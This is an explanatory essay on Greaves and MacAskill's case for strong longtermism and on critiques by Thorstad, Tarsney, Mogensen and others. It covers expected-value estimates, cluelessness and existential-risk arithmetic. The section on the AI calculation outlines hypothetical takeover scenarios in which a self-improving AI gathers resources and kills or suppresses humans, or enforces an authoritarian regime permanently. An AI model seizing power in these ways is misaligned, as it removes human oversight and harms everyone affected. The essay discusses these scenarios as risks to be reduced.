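# Greaves and MacAskill's Case for Strong Longtermism and Its Critics

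## What the paper claims and the calculation behind it

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important thing about our actions today is their effect on the far future. Its standard defence is *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Plain longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well. In the strong version, this concern comes first, at least in the most important decisions. The "far future" means everything from some surprisingly distant date onwards, for example 100 years after the decision.

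Greaves and MacAskill argue that far more people may live after us than are alive now, and that some ways of spending money today have a small chance of improving those people's lives or of making sure that they live at all. When that small chance is multiplied by the enormous number of people, they argue, the product exceeds any good the same money could do within a century. Critics dispute the numbers, and some deny that we should multiply them at all.

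Greaves and MacAskill judge options by their ex ante value, which is their value given the information available at the time of the decision. A vaccine stockpile that nobody ever needs can still have been worth buying. They measure ex ante value by expected value, the average of an option's possible values, weighted by probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives. They initially rank outcomes by total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, so extra happy lives make it better. They regard both choices as simplifications and later argue that the conclusion holds without them. However, they suspect that they cannot drop their assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

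### Forerunners and versions

Nick Bostrom had made a similar calculation in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If the supercluster of galaxies around us holds some 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars and each could support ten billion people, then each second of delay in settling it loses about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) potential lives. Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should still put safety before speed. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of even a few million years wastes a small fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

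The main thesis of Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation is that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory, meaning the path our descendants' development takes over millions, billions and even trillions of years. This thesis covers more than survival and settlement, because a trajectory can go badly without ending. Beckstead needed a somewhat broader set of assumptions to support it than Bostrom's total utilitarianism. Greaves and MacAskill set out to make the case more rigorous, to show that it follows from many more moral and decision-theoretic views, and to add a thesis about duty to the one about value.

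They did this in stages. Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, centres on an imaginary donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 and will fund any project that improves the world. It claims that in "a wide class of decision situations" the best option belongs to a fairly small set of options whose long-run effects are best. The draft also has the barest form of the arithmetic. Let the far future begin at time *t* and history end at time *T*. If two actions differ in expected value by ΔS per year, on average, before *t* and by ΔL per year afterwards, the whole difference between them is

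*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL.

If civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, the expected far future is about 100,000 times as long as a near future of 100 years. Far-future effects then outweigh near-future ones if ΔL is more than a hundred-thousandth of ΔS. Greaves and MacAskill thought this a very low bar. How low it is depends on how quickly an action's effects fade. In 2019 they considered the "washing-out hypothesis", that these effects fade fast, the most serious objection to their view.

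The June 2021 text is a substantial rewrite. It replaces the draft's wide class of decision situations with "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and it starts from a whole society's spending, giving Shivani a secondary role. It renames attractor states "persistent states" and replaces the single assumption of 10¹⁵ future people with three estimates. According to *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, a comparison of the two texts, Greaves and MacAskill also changed their minds about where the argument is weakest. They now name the cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness (having no adequate basis for judging which option has the better long-run effects) and fanaticism (preferring a tiny chance of a benefit to the certainty of a large one whenever the uncertain benefit is big enough).

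The new definition changes the substance of the thesis, though the same comparison describes it as mainly a clearer version of the old one. The new thesis could be true if it held for only a few decisions, whereas the old one was about many. It also adds a second clause, about how much good the best options do and when.

Greaves and MacAskill also wrote a popular version with Elliott Thornley, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021). The academic paper appeared as chapter 2 of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access volume from Oxford University Press that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, which searches the volume for new ideas, lists the chapter among updated versions of ideas already in print. The definitions and figures below come from the paper's June 2021 version.

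### The thesis and the condition behind it

The thesis about value is axiological strong longtermism, or ASL. (Its counterpart about what one ought to do is deontic strong longtermism, DSL.) ASL makes two claims about the most important decisions that people and societies now face:

- (i) any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future;
- (ii) any option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

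If clause (i) holds, one can find the good options by looking at far-future effects first and leaving the rest for later. Clause (ii) is about where the value of those options lies. Greaves and MacAskill measure the benefits in both clauses against simply wasting the money or time in question. An option is near-best if its benefit is proportionally close to the largest available. Near-future benefits can still be large, as saving a child from malaria is on any account. The claim is only that some available far-future benefits are many times larger.

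Greaves and MacAskill argue for the two clauses indirectly, through a simpler condition, the benefit ratio. The condition is that the highest far-future benefits one can get without net harm to the near future are many times greater than the highest near-future benefits one can get at all. They prove that clause (ii) follows from this, and that clause (i) does too once one sets aside options that do net harm in the near future.

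For example, suppose the most good anyone can do in the near future is 1 unit, and the most in the far future, without near-future harm, is 100 units. The best option is then worth at least 100 units, so any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of those 90 units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future. The option therefore does at least 89 times as much good in the far future as in the near future, which is clause (ii), and achieves at least 89 of the 100 far-future units available, which is clause (i).

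The thesis is about every near-best option, but to establish the benefit ratio, Greaves and MacAskill need only find one option with large enough far-future benefits and an upper limit on the near-future benefits available.

The decisions in question are how a society or an individual such as Shivani spends money that isn't restricted to one cause, and how an individual chooses a career. Greaves and MacAskill use "most important" to mean most significant for the well-being of present and future beings alike, because the thesis would be trivial if the phrase meant most important for the far future. They suspect that far-future effects also dominate in other decisions, such as whether to have a child, but ASL does not depend on this. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) likewise describes the standard case as one about a small set of risks and a small set of choice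 situations. A hospital manager choosing between two scanners can accept ASL without changing how they decide.

### The near-future benchmark

Greaves and MacAskill use bednets to set an upper limit on near-future benefits. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated nets in malarial regions save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. Greaves and MacAskill assume that this rate would hold even if a society spent very large sums, which favors the case for near-future spending.

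Greaves and MacAskill concede that they cannot prove bed nets are the best way to spend money on the near future. Some speculative project might do more good, and so might work to reduce the suffering of animals in factory farms, which they leave out to avoid comparing species. They argue that even a large upward correction to the near-future figure would change little. That is true where the far-future figure is millions of times higher, but much less true where it is ten times higher, as in one of the cases below.

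The benchmark also leaves out the effects of nets on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill think it unlikely that saving children from malaria is also the best way to improve the next million years, since it would be a suspicious coincidence if one intervention were best for both the near term and the far future.

### How many people are still to come

The comparison also requires an expected number of future beings, which depends partly on how long humanity lasts. Considering only natural causes of extinction, the age of our species suggests that it will last at least another 87,000 years. Mammalian species last between half a million and six million years on average. Longer timescales are also relevant because humans are unusually widespread and well equipped. Mass extinctions occur once every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years.

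Settling space or creating digital sentience, meaning conscious artificial minds, would raise the total number of future beings beyond what the Earth can hold. Greaves and MacAskill count artificial minds as future beings if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. They take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who conservatively estimated the sustainable population in each and made a best guess of its duration.

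| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lifespan of a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The totals in the last column differ by up to 31 orders of magnitude, so the largest scenario that gets any real credence (degree of belief) effectively determines the expected number of future lives. A credence of 0.01% in the Milky Way scenario without digital life adds 10³² expected lives, and how one spreads the remaining 99.99% over the smaller scenarios then hardly matters. Pessimism has much less effect, since giving even odds to there being no future people at all only halves the expected number.

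Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, which they make their main estimate. This is cautious by the table's figures, since a one-in-a-trillion credence in that same Milky Way scenario would be enough to produce it. But they recognise that a reader might distrust a conclusion that depends on tiny credences in galactic settlement, so they repeat every calculation with two lower figures. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, comes from a one-in-a-billion credence in the Solar System scenario, with no credence in digital minds or wider settlement. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, at ten billion lives per century. In *Summary*, a digest of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Thornley derives the same 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years.

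### Persistent states

A large future supports the argument only if something we do now makes a lasting difference to it, and most actions probably don't. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for cases involving persistent states. A persistent state is a set of conditions the world could be in at a single moment, such that once the world is in the set, we should expect it to stay there for an extremely long time. There may be two or more such states, one much better than another, and the world may not yet be in any of them but might be soon. If so, and if we can change the odds of which state it enters, the effect of doing so lasts as long as the state does.

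Human extinction is the clearest example, because if we die out, the chance that humans evolve again is minuscule. Greaves and MacAskill hold that humanity's survival is also a persistent state, because its expected duration is vast even given the risks we face. This doesn't quite fit the recipe, since the world is already in a state where humanity exists. If lives are on average well worth living, total utilitarianism implies that survival is much better than extinction at any given time, and the difference accumulates for as long as humanity would have lasted. Reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then equivalent to saving a million lives on the restricted estimate, and ten quadrillion on the main one.

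### The asteroid sum

The next step is to find something that reduces the risk at a known cost. Greaves and MacAskill regard asteroid detection as the most scientifically robust case. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey, begun in 1996, had cost $71 million and had found all asteroids at least 10 kilometres across over more than 99% of the sky. Whether finding the rest would be worth the money can be calculated as follows.

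1. The chance that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million.
2. If one hits, the chance that it causes human extinction is 1%.
3. If we see it coming, efforts to deflect it and to prepare bunkers and food stores reduce that extinction risk by 5%.
4. Multiplying these gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion.
5. Finding the remaining asteroids with near-certainty would cost at most $1.2 billion, which is 12 million lots of $100. Each $100 therefore reduces extinction risk by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

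Multiplying this by the expected number of future beings gives roughly 300,000 lives per $100 on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low estimate and 0.00003 on the restricted one. Nets save 0.025 lives per $100. Asteroid detection therefore saves some ten million times as many lives per dollar as nets on the main estimate and about twelve times as many on the low estimate. On the restricted estimate, nets save about 900 times as many as asteroid detection.

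The 1% and 5% figures are unmeasured assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill take from Newberry and call fairly conservative. On the main estimate, both could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and detection would still do more good than nets. On the low estimate, a single tenfold error, or a near-future project ten times better than nets, would make the two options about equally good, and "many times greater" would no longer be true.

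The calculation breaks even at an expected future population of about 9 × 10¹⁶. If humanity stayed on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, it would have to be certain to last some 900 million years to reach that figure, which is nearly the whole time the planet stays habitable. A credence of about one in ten billion in the Solar System scenario would also be enough. Asteroid detection therefore passes the test only if we expect humanity to survive for a very long time or give at least a tiny credence to scenarios of a very different kind.

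Spending to reduce other risks gives better returns. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who applied three methods and put the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next 100 years at between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method that gives the highest risk and take the geometric mean of the other two, about 1 in 22,000. They then suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk by 1%.

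| Lives per $100 | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, money already spent | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Bednets, near-future benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, the original survey still beat nets, but only by a factor of two. That money has already been spent, and because the survey succeeded, the next $100 buys much less. Pandemic spending falls just short of nets on the same estimate. Greaves and MacAskill nevertheless maintain that the benefit ratio holds even on this estimate. Of their worked examples of what a society could still fund, only work on the risks of advanced AI supports that claim, which they put at 100 lives per $100.

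## Can action now change the far future? The AI case and its critics

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI has weaker data behind it than their other estimates. They concede there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how much good AI safety work does per dollar.

### The AI calculation

The argument is about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly outperform humans in virtually every cognitive domain of interest. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways such a system could determine the course of history. In a takeover, a human-level AI redesigns itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. It then gathers resources and removes threats, because both help with almost any aim it might have, and kills humans or permanently suppresses them. In an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian state builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent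 rebellions, an AI army rules out a coup, and the ruler, before dying, hands power to an AI with the same goals.

Both outcomes would be persistent states, since software does not age and can copy itself indefinitely. Neither would necessarily leave the universe empty. A ruling AI might settle other star systems with a workforce of artificial minds that matter morally, so the value of the outcome depends largely on how well those minds would live. On total utilitarianism, a galaxy populated by contented machines could even be a good outcome. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this complication by counting only catastrophes at least as bad as human extinction.

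Their calculation is short:

1. The chance of such an AI catastrophe in the next century is at least 0.1%.
2. Spending $1 billion on carefully targeted work would avert at least 1% of these catastrophes, which lowers the overall risk by 1 in 100,000.
3. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion.

Each $100 spent this way is worth as much as saving a trillion lives on the main population estimate, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted one.

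The 0.1% has some support. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2018 survey in which 352 leading AI researchers gave a median risk of 5%, and a 2008 survey that found the same median among participants at a conference on global catastrophes. People who attend such conferences probably worry more than most, but this bias is less of a concern with the AI researchers. The 1% for $1 billion is Greaves and MacAskill's own guess.

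The spending figure behind the argument is also from 2020, when Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on these risks and spent under $30 million a year on them. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. But on the restricted estimate, a dollar spent on AI work does 4,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on bed nets. If spending grew a hundredfold and the value of the next dollar fell in proportion, it would still do 40 times as much. This advantage disappears if the extra work achieves nothing or makes AI more dangerous.

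### Do the effects wash out?

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the washing-out hypothesis is true of some decisions, and some historical evidence supports it. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* draws on persistence studies, a field of economics that looks for lasting effects of past events. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Researchers have reported apparent exceptions, such as the African slave trade's effect on social trust, but others dispute many of them.

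This evidence is about shocks from which societies can recover. Thorstad accepts that humanity cannot recover from extinction. But the benefit of preventing extinction can still fade, because something else may cause human extinction later.

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney models a foundation's choice between two ways to spend $1 million. It can fund health programmes in poor countries, which Tarsney credits with 10,000 years of healthy life, or it can try to reduce existential risk, which raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by a tiny amount, *p*. The benefit of reducing the risk lasts until some event cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that was saved, or another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere that would have taken our place if we had died out. Tarsney assumes these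 events occur at a constant yearly rate *r*, so the probability that the benefit still exists after *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

Tarsney chose most of the inputs to favour the health programmes. He supposes that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only to improve its chance of survival, that chance would rise by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

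The first case assumes that we never leave the Earth and that life here keeps producing six billion years of healthy life annually. The expected benefit is roughly *p* × 6 billion ÷ *r*. This exceeds 10,000 healthy years only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year, or one cancelling event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers this requirement extremely demanding.

The result is very different if our descendants settle space. Tarsney assumes they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time, and reducing existential risk is the better option whenever *r* is below 1.35 in 10,000 per year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. It isn't obvious that *r* is that low, though it might be.

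Since nobody knows *r*, Tarsney argues that we should average over its possible values. A one-in-a-thousand credence that we settle space, combined with a one-in-a-thousand credence that *r* would then be at most one in a million, is enough to make risk reduction about 47 times better than the health programmes. With more generous inputs, risk reduction can also be better in the Earthbound case. If *p* were one in ten billion and the Solar System held a hundred times as much value as today, this would hold even with *r* as high as 0.6% a year. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection if we simply maximise expected value. On some plausible views, though, it survives only because of tiny probabilities of astronomical value, which brings back the problem of fanaticism.

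### If risk is high, the future is short

Many longtermists also believe that existential risk is high today. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six by 2100. David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of risk need not make reducing it more valuable.

Thorstad uses a model from Ord in which each century of human life is worth *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. (Tarsney uses a yearly risk rather than one per century.) The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ. Adding up the centuries gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which at a risk of 20% is only four centuries' worth.

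Now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, leaving later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* · *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, which together make *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*f* · *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* · *v*.

The level of risk cancels out because, when risk is higher, a given proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more but saves a shorter future. If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points and the future saved is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1 centuries.

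Thorstad tries several ways of raising this number. Later centuries might be worth more than ours, for example because more people live in them. Or today's efforts might reduce risk in every future century, but a 10% cut in every century's risk is still worth only 0.56 centuries. The "time of perils" hypothesis does make a large difference. Under it, risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if we survive the present period. The table applies Thorstad's formulas to a 10% cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%. In the last three rows, risk eventually falls to 0.01% per century.

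| Assumption about the future | Gain, in present centuries |
|---|---|
| Constant risk, constant value | 0.1 |
| Constant risk, value grows in proportion to time | 0.5 |
| Constant risk, value grows with the square of time | 4.5 |
| Risk falls after 1 century | 200 |
| Risk falls after 10 centuries | 27 |
| Risk falls after 50 centuries | 0.1 |

So the perilous period must be short, and risk must fall steeply afterwards. If risk fell only to 1% after one century, the gain would be 2 centuries, a hundredth of the 200 in the table.

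The same reasoning lowers the AI estimate. If ten billion people live in each century and total risk stays at 20% per century, survival is worth 50 billion lives, compared with 10¹⁴ in the restricted estimate. Spending $100 would then save 0.05 lives instead of 100. This is only twice as many as nets save, so it is hardly "many times greater".

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported. Its defenders, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, say that we have acquired the power to destroy ourselves before learning to control it, and that we will be fairly safe once we have learned. We would have to learn quickly. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of how this would happen depends mainly on safety research cutting risk exponentially and fast. Settling other planets would protect us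 from asteroids but, as Tarsney points out, much less from engineered pathogens or hostile AI. The risks that worry us most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, and new ones may follow.

A longtermist can reply that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. With a 1% credence that risk falls to 0.01% after this century, the same $100 of AI work saves about one life, 40 times as many as nets. AI also provides a mechanism for such a fall, which earlier technologies didn't, because a superintelligence able to hold power for as long as civilisation lasts could presumably also suppress other threats to it. Anyone who thinks AI could permanently entrench itself therefore has some reason to expect a steep fall in risk. Thorstad's result is strongest against people who expect high risk to continue indefinitely and still call reducing it astronomically valuable.

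In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. One mistake is to treat risk over the whole future as if we could reduce it directly. Nick Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. That reduction is more demanding than it sounds, because for humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of surviving a billion years, the risk in every century would have to be below two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

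Another mistake is to ignore other existential risks. By one of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's methods, spending $250 billion against pandemics costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20% per century, Thorstad's correction raises this to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the spending lowers pandemic risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health work. If total risk is 1%, the first correction barely changes the cost, and both together raise it to between $1,800 and $5,000. The third mistake is to neglect population dynamics. Estimates often assume a full planet, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that population will fall well below one billion.

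### How many decisions, and when to act

Thorstad also argues that long-run effects dominate in far fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. For most options, the probability of a lasting effect falls faster than its size grows. Possible good and bad effects largely cancel out, because we know so little about which is more likely. Even if some unusual option would transform the future, the person deciding probably hasn't thought of it.

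Thorstad grants that the asteroid survey may avoid all three problems. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, extinction is permanent, and Congress had a workable plan to consider. AI is a harder case. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, put at least $30 million and a lot of work into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. In late 2023, after a dispute over safety, they lost their seats on its board. Thorstad adds that the money may have helped build dangerous systems.

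The 2021 version of strong longtermism is only about the most important decisions, so a narrow scope is compatible with it. The doubts about AI are more damaging, because the argument depends on AI when the population estimate is low. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a society unsure of its options can fund research into better ones or save money until a good opportunity appears. They say that critics can defeat the argument on grounds of intractability only by showing that no option available now has more than a negligible effect on the far future's expected value, and that none is likely to turn up later. That is hard to show, but research and saving help only if someone eventually finds a good option and uses the money well.

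Saving also raises the question of when to act. MacAskill has argued elsewhere that ours is unlikely to be the most influential time in history, which he calls the "hinge of history". If humanity has 10,000 centuries ahead of it, a century chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential one. Raising that starting probability to a high one would take very strong evidence, which MacAskill did not think we had. People in the future will probably also know more about how to do good.

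This argument supports patience, while the AI argument supports acting before superintelligence arrives. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because a century can be enormously important without being the most important one, and AI may be the strong evidence that MacAskill was asking for. But if AI does settle the future permanently, a fund that opens afterwards will have little left to influence. How much to save therefore depends heavily on how likely AI is to settle the future soon.

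### Making a surviving future better

MacAskill now gives this possibility considerable weight. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) define "lock-in" as civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. One route is an AI that enforces a constitution forever, keeping backup copies of itself and checking that its goals haven't changed. Another is the division of space, because if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first may keep it indefinitely. Earlier events could matter too. A dictator who stays in power for ten years might use them to gain another twenty, and reach advanced AI within that time.

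MacAskill and Assadi keep strong longtermism but reject "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They split the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do, with the subscript *b* for doing nothing and *x* for the action. The gain from the action is

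(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) · *K_b* + *Pₓ* · (*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

The first term is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of making a surviving future better.

Their main example is a world government. In it, terrorists can soon build weapons that would kill everyone, and a strong world government would lower this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a surviving future is worth 100 without the government, the first term, the gain from lower extinction risk, is +1, and the second, the loss from a less valuable future, is −5. Expected value falls about 4%, from 99 to 95, but the recommendation to create the government still follows from Maxipok.

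Bostrom argues in defence that most of the likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. This might be true if every decent civilisation eventually found its way to the best values. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could choose never to learn. It might also be true if value had an upper limit that any flourishing society would nearly reach. However, they find it implausible that badness has a limit too, so terrible futures would still differ greatly in value. A third possible reason is that the best use of resources is so much better than all others that only futures devoted to it count. They are agnostic about this, but point out that different groups may divide up space, and only some may put their share to the best use. The total value could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible.

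This widens the range of projects that longtermists might fund to include the legal rights of digital minds, rules for claiming other star systems and time limits on major treaties. It also makes Thorstad's doubts about forecasting more pressing. Most people can agree that extinction would be bad, but with a real treaty it would be hard to say even whether the effect was positive or negative. The 5% in the example is assumed.

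### The case without longtermism

The case for reducing AI risk may not require longtermism. In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They want longtermists to campaign for that policy, since voters would not accept the extreme sacrifices that strong longtermism might require.

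The AI figures above illustrate this. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, this saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. Nets, at $4,000 per life, are still cheaper. But that is for a risk of 0.1%. At 5%, the median given by AI researchers, the cost is $250 per life, one-sixteenth the cost of nets, even without counting future people.

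A government that cares only about its own citizens could reach a similar conclusion. The United States has about 340 million people, so even at the 0.1% risk, $1 billion would save 3,400 of them, at around $290,000 each. Thorstad notes that many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 a year, the spending is worthwhile if those people live another fifteen years. These estimates rely on the same guess as the longtermist ones, that $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes, so they are no more reliable.

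Longtermism mostly adds a reason to keep spending after the cheap opportunities are gone, when the benefit to people alive today no longer justifies the next dollar. The strength of that reason depends on how long we expect humanity to last. On the restricted estimate, there are 12,500 future lives at stake for every person alive today. If risk stays at 20% per century, there are about five. At that ratio, future lives might still provide most of the case for reducing AI risk, but it is doubtful that the future benefits would be "much larger" than the near-term ones, as strong longtermism requires.

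## Deciding with unknown effects, tiny probabilities and aversion to risk

The estimates so far all multiply a probability by a number of lives. That makes sense only if we can assign probabilities to effects thousands of years away and should act on the product even when the probability is tiny.

### Two kinds of cluelessness

Nobody can foresee most of the consequences of their actions. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that this ignorance is harmless in some cases and serious in others.

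Helping an old lady across the road is a harmless case of unknown effects. It delays both people by a few seconds, and they delay others, some of whom will conceive a child that day. The delay changes which child they conceive, and so everything that child and its descendants do. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the help did, and they don't actually cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract a fixed amount of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number.

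Greaves argues that these effects do cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, a situation called simple cluelessness. The argument relies on a principle of indifference, by which we should give two possibilities equal credence when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. A book of unknown colour would have a one-half chance of being red if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", and a much smaller chance if we list every colour. Greaves concedes that nobody has stated the right restrictions, but thinks that exact counterparts like the two dictator stories clearly deserve equal credence. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this, arguing that the distinction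 between simple and complex cases doesn't hold.

In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to think that one action has systematically better long-run effects, reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is bednets. Saving a child adds a person to the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Even if we knew the net effect on population, we would still disagree about whether a larger population was good or bad. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These considerations aren't symmetric, so the principle of indifference gives us no reason to treat them as cancelling out.

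### Using many probabilities instead of one

Some philosophers think that evidence this mixed calls for imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions rather than a single function that assigns one number to each possibility. If the evidence doesn't settle whether a probability is 20% or 60%, the set includes functions that assign it 20%, functions that assign it 60%, and functions that assign it values in between.

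An option's expected value can differ from one function to another, so choosing between options requires a further rule. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it the higher expected value. If the functions rank two options differently, either choice is permissible.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applies this rule to a seemingly easy choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for one seriously ill child. If the far future matters as much as longtermists think, the difference in total expected value depends almost entirely on long-run effects. Distributing bed nets might change economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, any of which could slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction.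 A change in that risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might outweigh the child's life. Mogensen thinks that a reasonable set of probability functions will include at least one that favours Make-A-Wish, so someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

Mogensen admits that this rests largely on intuition, since there is no accepted theory of how wide the set should be. The maximality rule also has odd results. Suppose one bet pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while another does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, yet the rule allows someone unsure enough about the claim to refuse each in turn. Judging options by their lowest expected value avoids this, but it requires constant pessimism.

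Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, takes the less radical view that we do have a best guess about such effects, but a fragile one that new evidence could easily change. On this view, we should look for that evidence, and we can still rank the options in the meantime.

Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether credences should be imprecise. They argue that strong longtermism holds either way, because the credences that would defeat it are unreasonable. As an example of such credences, they suppose that there will be 10¹⁴ future people, that the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion of spending would avert 0.001% of that risk. Each $100 would then save 0.001 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 if spent on malaria nets. They think no reasonable person would hold all three beliefs. They also think that, if credences are imprecise, no reasonable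 set of credence functions would include one that gives this result, though they find this less clear.

The example makes the argument look harder to defeat than it is. It cuts the AI figure by a factor of 100,000, but a factor of 4,000 would make it equal to the figure for nets. Thorstad's assumption of constant high risk, described above, reduces it to 0.05 lives without changing either AI number.

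The example also varies only how much good the spending does, not whether it does good. Suppose that on one function in the set, $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes, and on another it causes a tenth as many as it averts on the first. On the restricted population estimate, the effect of $100 then ranges from saving 100 lives to losing 10. On the main estimate, it ranges from saving a trillion lives to losing 100 billion. Assuming a larger future population widens the range, but it remains just as unclear whether the spending does good or harm.

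Greaves and MacAskill's best answer comes from their reply to simple cluelessness. They argue that funding AI safety is meant to make AI safer, and that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think success no more likely than the opposite. That seems right as a best guess. Someone with imprecise credences needs a stronger argument, because every probability function in their set must favor the funding, and the history of OpenAI's early donors makes it hard to exclude every function on which such spending backfires.

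### The possibilities nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill also consider a more basic worry. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably never have thought of helping the scientific revolution to start sooner. We may be missing something just as important. They call this conscious unawareness, and give three reasons why it leaves the expected-value method intact:

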